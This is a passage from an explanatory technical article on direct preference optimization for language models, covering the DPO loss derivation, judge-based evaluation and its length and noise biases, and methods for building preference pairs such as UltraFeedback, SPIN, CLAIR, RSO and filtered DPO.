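# Offline direct preference optimization: how methods differ in responses, preference signals, regularisation and supervised fine-tuning

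## How does direct preference optimization learn from pairs of answers?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses and a label for which response is better, and training shifts the model's probabilities towards the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method as a simpler way to get a result that developers had previously achieved through reinforcement learning. Researchers have since published dozens of variants, many changing only a line or two of the original loss.

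A language model in this setting is a *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or word fragments). Pre-training on a large body of text gives the model knowledge and fluency but doesn't reliably make it answer questions well. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to raise the probability of example responses. The model learns to imitate these examples, but they don't show that one answer is better than another it might just as easily have produced. Comparisons between answers provide this information, and people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one.

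Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons in two further stages. First, developers sample pairs of responses from the SFT model, ask people to choose between them, and train a separate *reward model* to predict the choices. Then the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This works, but it takes a lot of memory. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that classic RLHF keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO keeps two.

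### From a reward to a loss

Both methods start from the same assumption about what a preference is. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired comparisons, gives every response a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$. The probability that a person prefers one response to another then depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

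Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward advantage of 1 gives 73%, and an advantage of 2 gives 88%. Real preferences can violate this model's assumptions, and DPO inherits two resulting problems that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes. Preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, when different qualities decide different comparisons. Annotators with different tastes also don't share a single hidden score.

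In RLHF, the policy should earn a high reward without straying far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y)}_{\text{average reward}} \;-\; \beta\,\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)}_{\text{drift}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the SFT model, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution is from the reference model's. The coefficient β controls how strongly this divergence is penalised. The penalty keeps the policy among responses that the reward model can score accurately, and it discourages collapse into one high-scoring answer.

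DPO takes this objective and solves it on paper. The KL divergence is itself an average, under the policy, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the whole objective fits inside one expectation. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and the reward then folds into the logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right] = \min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\tilde\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

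The new denominator, $\tilde\pi(y\mid x) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, is the reference model's distribution, reweighted by reward. Its values do not sum to 1, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum, the *partition function* $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it one. The objective then becomes a KL divergence between the policy and this reweighted distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

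$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy adjusts the reference model's probabilities in favour of responses with higher reward. If one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's increases from the reference model's value by a factor of about 2.7 when β = 0.1, but only about 1.2 when β = 0.5.

Nobody can compute this policy directly, because $Z(x)$ sums over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

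$$r(x,y) = \beta\left[\log Z(x) + \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The troublesome sum is still there. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same number in both, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a preference that contains two language models and no reward model. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, choose the parameters θ that make the observed labels most probable, and the result is the DPO loss:

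$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big], \qquad \hat r_i = \beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)\big]$$

The average runs over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of labelled pairs. In each pair, $y_w$ (w for winning) is the *chosen* response and $y_l$ is the *rejected* one. Each $\hat r$ is an *implicit reward*, equal to β times a log-ratio. The log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. The *margin* is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's.

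Rafailov and colleagues proved that rewards in this log-ratio form can represent the preferences and best policy of any reward function, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. This is because two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy, and every family of such functions contains exactly one member of the log-ratio form. The proof concerns the optimum, however. Raheja and Pochhi point out that nothing in DPO enforces the KL constraint during training, and they give this as the reason DPO overfits more easily than PPO. When the labels are unanimous, the KL penalty can fail altogether.

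### What one pair does to the model

The gradient of the loss shows what happens at each training step:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Following this gradient downhill pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ sets the strength of the push. It approaches 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair badly wrong and 0 when they already rank it correctly by a wide margin. The factor is important, since Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the model degenerate. (An appendix to their paper prints the factor with the two rewards swapped, which is a slip. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, a course lecture on DPO, derives it line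 by line and arrives at the form given here.)

Take β = 0.1, the default in the original experiments, and suppose that training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 relative to the reference model and lowered that of the rejected response by 2. The implicit rewards are +0.2 and −0.2, so the margin is 0.4. The predicted probability that the chosen response wins is σ(0.4), about 0.60, and the loss is −log 0.60, about 0.51. The gradient weight is β × σ(−0.4), about 0.04. Some other cases at the same β:

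| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Predicted preference | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.050 |
| +2 | −2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.040 |
| −1 | −5 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.040 |
| −2 | +2 | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.060 |
| +20 | −20 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

Every pair begins in the top row because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. The loss depends only on the margin, so log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one give the same loss as +2 and −2, even though the chosen response has become less likely in the first case.

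The example also shows how β affects training. A gap of 4 between the log-ratios means that the policy has multiplied the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by $e^4$, or about 55. At β = 0.1, this shift corresponds to only a 60% preference, and the pair's push on the policy is still four fifths of its initial strength. At β = 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same shift corresponds to an 88% preference, and the push has fallen to a quarter of its initial strength. With a larger β, training can therefore settle closer to the reference model.

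### Offline training and on-policy data

The original form of DPO is *offline*, meaning it trains on a fixed dataset, with no new responses or labels added during training. PPO is *online* because the policy generates new responses throughout training. A related but separate distinction is whether data is *on-policy*, meaning that it comes from the model being trained. Writers use this term both for samples from the current model and for samples from the checkpoint it started from. The difference matters because the policy begins to move away from that checkpoint at the first update.

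A dataset can therefore come entirely from the starting model and still be offline. For example, the standard recipe in Rafailov and colleagues is to sample two responses per prompt from the reference model, label them, freeze the dataset, and then train on it. Their three experiments followed this recipe to different degrees.

In a test on film reviews, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a small early language model, then sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and formed all six pairs from each set of four. A sentiment classifier labelled the more positive text in each pair as chosen. Training was offline, on data from the starting checkpoint. Because the classifier defined the true reward, the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method obtained for a given KL divergence. DPO obtained the most at every level of divergence, even compared with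 a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores.

The experiment on summarising Reddit posts reused human comparisons of outputs from a different, similarly trained SFT model. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. The dialogue experiment used 170,000 conversations with response pairs from an unidentified large model. No matching SFT model existed, so the reference was Pythia-2.8B, a base model, first trained on the chosen responses. DPO was the only computationally efficient method in this test to improve on the dataset's chosen responses. These results were strong for such a simple loss, but the largest model had 6 billion parameters, and the dialogue test had no working PPO model for comparison. It used the best of 128 sampled responses as a rough substitute.

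*Iterative DPO* lies between offline and online training. Developers sample responses from the current model, label them, run DPO on them, and repeat with the updated model. Each round is offline but uses new data from the latest model. In a single offline run, as Lambert notes, the dataset and β determine how far the final model ends up from the reference model. An online method can keep adjusting the model using fresh samples.

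### How researchers measure the result

Most comparisons of DPO variants report a *win rate*, which is how often a judge, usually another language model, picks the trained model's answer over a baseline's. Rafailov and colleagues checked their GPT-4 judge against volunteers. When comparing DPO summaries with PPO ones, GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% or 70% of verdicts, depending on its instructions, and people agreed with each other on 65%. The win rates varied more with the judge and the instruction. People picked the DPO summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 picked it 47% of the time under a simple instruction, which favoured long and repetitive summaries, and 54% when the instruction also asked about concision.

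Length is the best-known weakness of such judges, and AlpacaEval 2 includes a correction for it. The benchmark puts 805 instructions both to the model under test and to GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4 Turbo also serves as judge, giving a probability that the tested model's answer is better. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked one and the same GPT-4 model to be concise or to be detailed, and its raw win rate went from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

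$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big((\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi\,\tanh\big(\tfrac{\Delta\text{length}}{\text{s.d.}}\big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The first term represents the model's quality relative to the baseline, the second the difference in length, and the third the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over instructions gives the *length-controlled win rate*, an estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the same concise and detailed prompts moved the score only between 41.9% and 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers were nearly twice as long as those of Claude 3 Opus, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places. Raw win rates from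 early DPO papers are therefore suspect. The correction removes the effect of length but not other biases, such as a judge's preference for lists or for its own writing.

Arena-Hard has more difficult questions. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected 500 mostly technical prompts from 200,000 in Chatbot Arena. The judge writes its own solution, then grades the two answers on a five-point scale, once in each order to offset any bias towards the answer shown first. A Bradley-Terry model converts the verdicts into scores. An optional *style control* adds answer length and formatting to that model as extra terms. Telling Llama-3.1-70B to answer in more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without the control, but lowered it from 41.7 to 39.8 with the control.

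Style may be harder to separate from substance than such corrections suggest. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) includes a factor analysis of 12,000 GPT-4o judgments on Arena-Hard, in which the ratings for correctness, completeness and style all loaded at about 0.8 on a single factor. This does not prove that the judge mistook polish for accuracy, because good answers may tend to be good in every respect. But a high correctness rating is weaker evidence of correctness alone than one would like.

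A judge's verdict on the same pair of answers can also change from one run to the next. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 repeatedly judge the same two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts, with identical instructions and randomness set to zero. Between runs, 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed between win, tie and loss, but the total score moved by only about one point because the changes mostly cancelled out. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found a much lower rate with Gemini 2.5 Pro, around 5% on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and a range from 0.13% to 9.7% across judges. Part of the gap probably comes from how closely matched the answers were. The two models in Yorke's test scored almost the same, and a rerun changed 43.4% of the outcomes that had been ties but only about 5% of the clearest ones.

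This noise is tolerable for a leaderboard, up to a point. Ayyagari's main judge kept the same top models in all ten reruns, but four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring ranks were too small to distinguish from chance, mainly because the benchmarks have a limited number of prompts. Changing the judge affected the rankings more. Of 15 expected orderings between pairs of models, 12 survived every rerun of one judge, but only 8 survived every judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 judge models and 541,000 judgments, warns against taking repeatability as a sign of quality, because judges that give the same verdict every time often have a severe position bias. For example, a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. A lead of a point or two under one judge is therefore very weak evidence that one DPO variant is better than another.

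Noise in the judge's verdicts also affects training when the same kind of judge labels the preference data. DPO learns from individual pairs, so a changed verdict swaps the chosen and rejected responses and reverses the direction of the training update. Most unstable verdicts concern answers of nearly equal quality, which limits the harm, but a stable benchmark score is not evidence that the individual labels are stable.

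Some papers skip the judge and report the average score from an explicit reward model. This needs few resources and avoids problems with answer order, but it is vulnerable to *over-optimisation*, which Raheja and Pochhi describe. As a policy moves away from its reference model, the reward model's score can keep rising while true quality peaks and then falls. If the same reward model also labelled the training pairs, a high score may show only that the policy has learned what that model rewards. This objection did not apply to the film-review experiment because its classifier defined success, but few practical tasks have such a classifier.

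### Four choices inside the loss

Variants of DPO differ in four places, and all four are visible once the loss includes an optional supervised term with coefficient α:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l) + \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big], \qquad \hat r_i = \beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)\big]$$

The responses in each pair could come from the starting model, a stronger or weaker model, or a person. The loss has no term for their source, so the source affects training only through the dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

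The preference signal determines which response is labelled $w$. It also justifies the function $\log\sigma$, which expresses the Bradley-Terry assumption. A label that records how much better the chosen response is, or that grades each response separately, calls for a different function.

In direct preference optimization, β and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ regularise training by limiting how far the trained model drifts from the reference. Some variants change how the loss penalises this drift, and others remove the reference model.

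The last term adds supervised fine-tuning (SFT) through a negative log-likelihood (NLL) loss on the chosen response. The original DPO sets this term to zero. SFT also affects training in a way the formula does not show, because the SFT model usually serves as both the starting point of $\pi_\theta$ and the frozen $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Published surveys divide the field along similar lines. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also derives its categories from parts of the loss: data strategy, learning framework, constraint mechanism and model property. Raheja and Pochhi use three axes (preference model, regularisation and data distribution) and treat a supervised term as a form of regularisation. It makes sense to treat fine-tuning separately because it alters the other choices. A developer who switches to a new SFT checkpoint usually replaces the reference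 model too, and pairs sampled from the old checkpoint are no longer on-policy, even though the loss formula is the same.

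## Where do the paired responses come from?

Developers produce preference pairs in roughly seven ways. Three use responses from other models and produce a dataset that anyone can download and train on. The other four need new responses from the model being trained. These methods take more work to repeat but give better results in most comparisons.

### Responses from other models

Anthropic's HH-RLHF is the best-known dataset of human comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers built it by chatting with language models. At each turn, a worker saw two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. On the helpfulness task, workers picked the more helpful and honest reply. On the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more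 harmful reply, so a developer who wants a harmless model has to treat the other reply as the preferred one.

Nearly all the replies came from models with 52 billion parameters. Anthropic first collected about 86,000 comparisons using a model that behaved as if its prompt were full of helpful dialogues. It then added a preference model, which usually picked the best of 16 samples, and collected about 54,000 more. Finally, it collected about 22,000 using a series of RLHF models that it updated about once a week.

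Having people compare responses takes a lot of paid time and relies on the crowdworkers' judgment. Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 of the pairs themselves and agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. The workers rarely checked facts and often preferred replies with links that did not work. Rafailov and colleagues used Anthropic's dataset for their dialogue experiment.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, replaced the human annotators with GPT-4 and drew the responses from a pool of 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 and Bard down to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. For each of 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, they picked four models at random and collected one response from each. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and had to explain its scores. It saw all four responses together so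 that it would apply one standard to them. Developers turn the scores into pairs afterwards. The full dataset yields 340,025 pairs, and a popular reduced version, UltraFeedback Binarized, keeps about 62,000.

Cui and colleagues used a mixed pool of models because, if all the good responses came from one model, training could reward that model's style instead of its quality. They included several sizes of the same model family, such as Llama-2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so that similar styles would appear at different levels of quality. The method still assumes that GPT-4's scores can stand in for human judgment. A reward model trained on these scores alone agreed with human choices an average of 66.8% of the time across four human-labelled datasets.

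*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares different pools of models for generating responses. Training on responses from 30 models raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.112, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain was 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest models, and 0.073 with the 15 smallest. It was only 0.017 with the 15 largest, perhaps because their responses were too similar to offer much contrast.

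The cheapest method needs no judge. A developer pairs a response from a strong model with one from a weak model and always labels the strong model's response as chosen. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, built such a dataset with Gemma-2-9B-IT as the strong model and Mistral-7B-Instruct as the weak one. The method assumes that the strong model's response is better on every prompt, but when they had a reward model label the same pairs, it agreed with only about 70% of the labels. The method can still work. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that training on such pairs from small models worked as well as training on a much more expensive dataset.

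### Responses from the model being trained

The standard method is to sample several responses from the starting model, score them, and keep the best and the worst. Suppose the starting model is asked why bread goes stale and writes five answers, with some randomness so that they differ. An explicit reward model gives them scores of 0.142, 0.118, 0.151, 0.137 and 0.121. The third answer becomes the chosen response and the second becomes the rejected one. These scores are invented, but the gap of 0.033 is realistic, since the average gap in Huang and Goyal's data was 0.028 for one starting model and 0.042 for another.

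Huang and Goyal generated five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, scored all 300,000 with a reward model, and paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. This method assumes that the starting model sometimes generates a good answer and that the reward model can identify it. Choosing the highest and lowest of five scores makes the second assumption riskier, because those scores are the most likely to contain large errors.

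*OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this recipe to an 8-billion-parameter agent for web research. Each "response" was a whole sequence of searches, page visits and reasoning. A language-model judge scored several attempts at each task, and the researchers paired each of the top two with each of the bottom two. In the bread example, this rule would give four pairs instead of one. DPO on about 21,000 such pairs raised the SFT model's scores on six benchmarks by 1.0 to 3.9 points.

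The researchers mainly wanted to reduce costs. In their test, 50 steps of online reinforcement learning cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They put the search cost of their offline method at zero. That figure can't include the live searches used to create the training examples, but a developer pays for those only once.

#### Sampling closer to the optimal policy

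Best-and-worst selection produces rejected responses that a well-trained model would seldom write. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, argue that both responses should instead come from the optimal policy $\pi^*$, the distribution DPO tries to estimate. Real datasets are limited, and pairs from $\pi^*$ concentrate the comparisons on responses that the trained model is likely to produce. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, the source should not matter as long as the pairs cover the relevant responses, because the Bradley-Terry formula applies to pairs from any source.

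Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ directly. The researchers' method, RSO, approximates it by filtering samples from the SFT model. It first trains a reward model on human comparisons, then samples 64 responses per prompt and accepts each one with probability

$$P(\text{accept } y) = \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the candidates it has not yet accepted. This works because $\pi^*$ is the SFT model's distribution multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$. The filter needs only the size of that factor relative to its largest value, and $Z(x)$ cancels.

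At β = 0.5, the researchers' setting, the procedure always accepts the best candidate, accepts one whose reward is 0.5 lower 37% of the time, and accepts one whose reward is 1.5 lower 5% of the time. It repeats until it has eight responses, then forms four pairs for the reward model to label. With a very large β, the procedure accepts every candidate, which is ordinary sampling from the SFT model. As β approaches zero, it keeps only the top scorers and so relies entirely on the reward model.

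RSO takes a lot of computation because it generates 64 responses to produce four pairs, but filtering those responses improves results beyond what the extra samples achieve alone. When Liu and colleagues paired all 64 responses without filtering, the trained summariser's win rate under an AI judge was 68.8%, compared with 71.9% when they used the eight filtered responses. A knockout tournament among all 64, which gives high-scoring responses more comparisons, did almost as well as filtering, at 71.1%.

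#### Demonstrations and revisions

A developer with good example responses can build response pairs without a reward model. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which treats each demonstration in an SFT dataset as the chosen response and the model's own answer to the same prompt as the rejected one. The model trained on these pairs with a DPO-style loss then generates a new set of rejected responses and becomes the next reference model.

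In one of their examples, the prompt is a question about how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The demonstration includes a caveat about having no current data and suggests buses. The model's own answer gives exact and probably invented percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking. After one round of training, the model's answer also included the caveat and left out the percentages.

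Under ideal conditions, each round of SPIN changes the policy as follows:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Here $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrations, and λ plays the role of β. Training makes responses more likely if they are more common among the demonstrations than in the model's output. Once the two distributions match, the ratio is 1 and training no longer changes the model, so the demonstrations limit what the model can achieve.

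Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for four rounds on 50,000 prompts from its SFT data. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2, with smaller gains each round, while further SFT on the full dataset added less than one point. After the first round, the model roughly matched one trained with DPO on 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs. OpenAI's models had generated the dialogues in the SFT dataset, although Chen and colleagues describe the demonstrations as human data. The experiment therefore paired a stronger model's text with the trained model's own and labelled the pairs by source.

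CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions) also uses the model's own answer as the rejected response. A stronger model revises that answer, changing as little as possible, and the revision becomes the chosen response. If the original contains one wrong sum, for instance, the revision might change only the sum and the conclusion that depends on it. Two independently written answers would probably also differ in length, tone and layout, and DPO would learn from those differences too.

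A small edit gives a cleaner signal because the terms for unchanged tokens cancel, fully or partly, in the loss. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each of which depends on the preceding text. Before the first edit, the two responses have the same tokens in the same context, so their terms cancel exactly in the margin. After the edit, the contexts differ, so the terms for shared tokens cancel only partly. The method assumes that the reviser improves the answer and doesn't simply impose its own style. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), which introduced CLAIR, reports that CLAIR's pairs improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct more than three comparable datasets did.

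### What does it cost to reuse old pairs?

Developers can use HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and source-labelled pairs with any new model without further sampling. Procedures that use the model's own output need new responses for each model, and SPIN needs them in every round. Developers can still reuse the prompts, the demonstrations and any reward model. They can also reuse the old pairs, but a different model wrote them, which creates a distribution mismatch because the responses may differ from anything the new model would write.

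Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse what the DPO loss leaves undetermined in this situation. The loss depends only on responses in the dataset. Suppose the reference model gives four responses, A to D, a probability of 25% each. The dataset compares only A with B, and its labels are best explained by a policy that makes A three times as likely as B. Two very different policies fit equally well:

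| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 3% | 1% | 95% | 1% |

The second policy almost always answers C, which appears in none of the dataset's comparisons. The RLHF objective would distinguish between the two policies, because it averages reward and drift over all the responses a policy generates.

Real training starts from the reference model, so it is unlikely to end up at such an extreme. Language models also generalise between responses. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair for one step, the probability of another response similar in meaning to the chosen one also rose. This generalisation lets DPO improve answers that are not in the dataset, but the loss does not measure whether those changes are good. Sampling from the current model during training would make it possible to check them, but would take more resources.

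Liu and colleagues compared stored pairs with fresh ones in an experiment that trained a 770-million-parameter model on two tasks. The AI judge's win rates are against reference texts, and the human figures are how often raters preferred each model's output among the three:

| Training pairs | Summaries, AI judge | Summaries, raters | Dialogue, AI judge | Dialogue, raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored human comparisons | 67.7% | 21% | 24.0% | 15% |
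| Samples from the SFT model | 69.0% | 10% | 39.6% | 22% |
| RSO samples | 71.9% | 48% | 41.0% | 31% |

On dialogue, most of the judged improvement came from switching to the model's own samples, and rejection sampling added only 1.4 points. On summaries, the raters disagreed with the AI judge and preferred the model trained on stored pairs to the one trained on ordinary SFT samples. People labelled the stored pairs, while a reward model labelled the fresh ones, so the gains from fresh pairs may come partly from the labels.

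Huang and Goyal avoided this problem by using the same prompts and the same reward model for every dataset except the source-labelled one. Their results are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and win rates on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o-mini as judge:

| Training pairs | Llama-2-7B, AlpacaEval | Llama-2-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3.2-1B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3.2-1B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
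| None (starting model) | 12.6 | 8.9 | 14.2 | 10.9 |
| Best and worst of 5, own samples | 22.4 | 16.7 | 22.8 | 18.9 |
| Best and worst of 5, Gemma | 15.9 | 11.6 | 24.6 | 15.9 |
| Best and worst of 5, Mistral | 15.5 | 10.4 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| Gemma against Mistral, reward-model label | 14.1 | 10.6 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
| Gemma against Mistral, source label | 13.3 | 6.7 | 10.3 | 14.9 |

The three best-and-worst datasets give the fairest test of mismatch because they differ only in which model wrote the responses. Llama-2 did clearly best with its own samples, by more than six points on AlpacaEval and five on Arena-Hard. For the smaller Llama-3.2, Gemma's responses did slightly better on AlpacaEval and worse on Arena-Hard. Mismatch therefore lowers scores, but responses from a stronger model can sometimes make up for it. Training on the source-labelled pairs left six of the models' eight scores lower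 than before training, counting two further measures.

Huang and Goyal explain these differences by how much of the contrast within a pair is useful. Their measure divides the difference in reward by the total difference between the two responses:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward gap, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference model. For Llama-2, $p_\Delta$ averaged 32 in pairs of its own samples, 92 in pairs of Gemma's samples and 226 in the Gemma-Mistral pairs. For Llama-3.2, $p_\Delta$ was lower in Gemma's pairs than in the model's own, which may be why Gemma's pairs worked so well for that model. Across many datasets, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in AlpacaEval score.

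This suggests that a developer could store several responses per prompt and, for each new model, choose the pair with the highest DCRM. The developer would have to compute the new model's probabilities for the stored responses but would save the computation of generating new ones. Huang and Goyal report that choosing pairs this way improved performance in every setting they tried, both with the model's own samples and with responses from other models.

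Kim and colleagues found a smaller benefit from fresh responses. They started from an 8-billion-parameter SFT model and UltraFeedback, and replaced each chosen response with the best of several samples from the model itself, as scored by a reward model. The resulting model beat one trained on the original pairs 52.7% of the time. After a second round of replacement and training, the figure rose to 58.6%. These results don't isolate the effect of mismatch, because selecting the best sample also changes the quality of the chosen response, and the second round adds training.

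### Dropping pairs that the model has overtaken

A stored dataset can also become outdated during training. A chosen response that is initially better than what the model would write may later be worse, but DPO will still push the model towards it. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) removes such pairs. At the start of each pass through the data, the current model writes one new response to every prompt. If a reward model scores the new response above the stored chosen one, the method permanently drops that pair. The model never trains on the new responses.

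The filter checks only the chosen response in each pair. Morimura and colleagues justify this by arguing that if training suppresses a good response labelled as rejected, the model still has many other good responses available, whereas promoting a poor response takes probability away from all the better ones.

In one test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, half the pairs in the training dataset had high-quality chosen responses. Filtered DPO did about as well on this mixture as ordinary DPO did on high-quality pairs alone. Another test used prompts from HH-RLHF, with a quarter of the responses from the original dataset and the rest from an SFT model. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate over the SFT model from 54.3% to 62.8% on helpfulness and from 89.1% to 94.4% on harmlessness, with GPT-4o as judge.

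The method is less simple than DPO because it adds a reward model and a round of generation for each pass through the data. A single sampled response is also a noisy test, since a lucky sample can remove a useful pair. Requiring the new response to win by a clear margin could reduce this risk, but it generally made the results worse. The largest model tested had 2.8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much filtering would help a larger model, which would outscore the stored responses more often and lose more of its training data.

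## Does the quality of the better response matter more than the gap?

Filtered DPO discards a pair once the model can write something better than the chosen response. This makes sense if a model learns mainly by moving towards good examples, but it may be wasteful if the model learns from the difference between two responses, because a mediocre answer can still be clearly better than a bad one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) take the first view in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, arguing that the quality of the chosen responses matters most and the quality of the rejected ones has a limited effect. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* sets out the second view, with experiments in which a model improves by training on pairs of responses from two weaker models.

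### What the loss does with each response

Pan and colleagues ask which policy minimises the DPO loss on a given dataset, whether or not a hidden reward produced the labels. For one prompt, let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones, and suppose the dataset draws the two independently. Their proof sets a derivative of the loss to zero, but there is a shorter route. Take any two responses, $a$ and $b$. The dataset contains $a$ as chosen and $b$ as rejected in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and the reverse in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The loss on this pair is lowest when the predicted probability that $a$ wins equals its actual share of wins:

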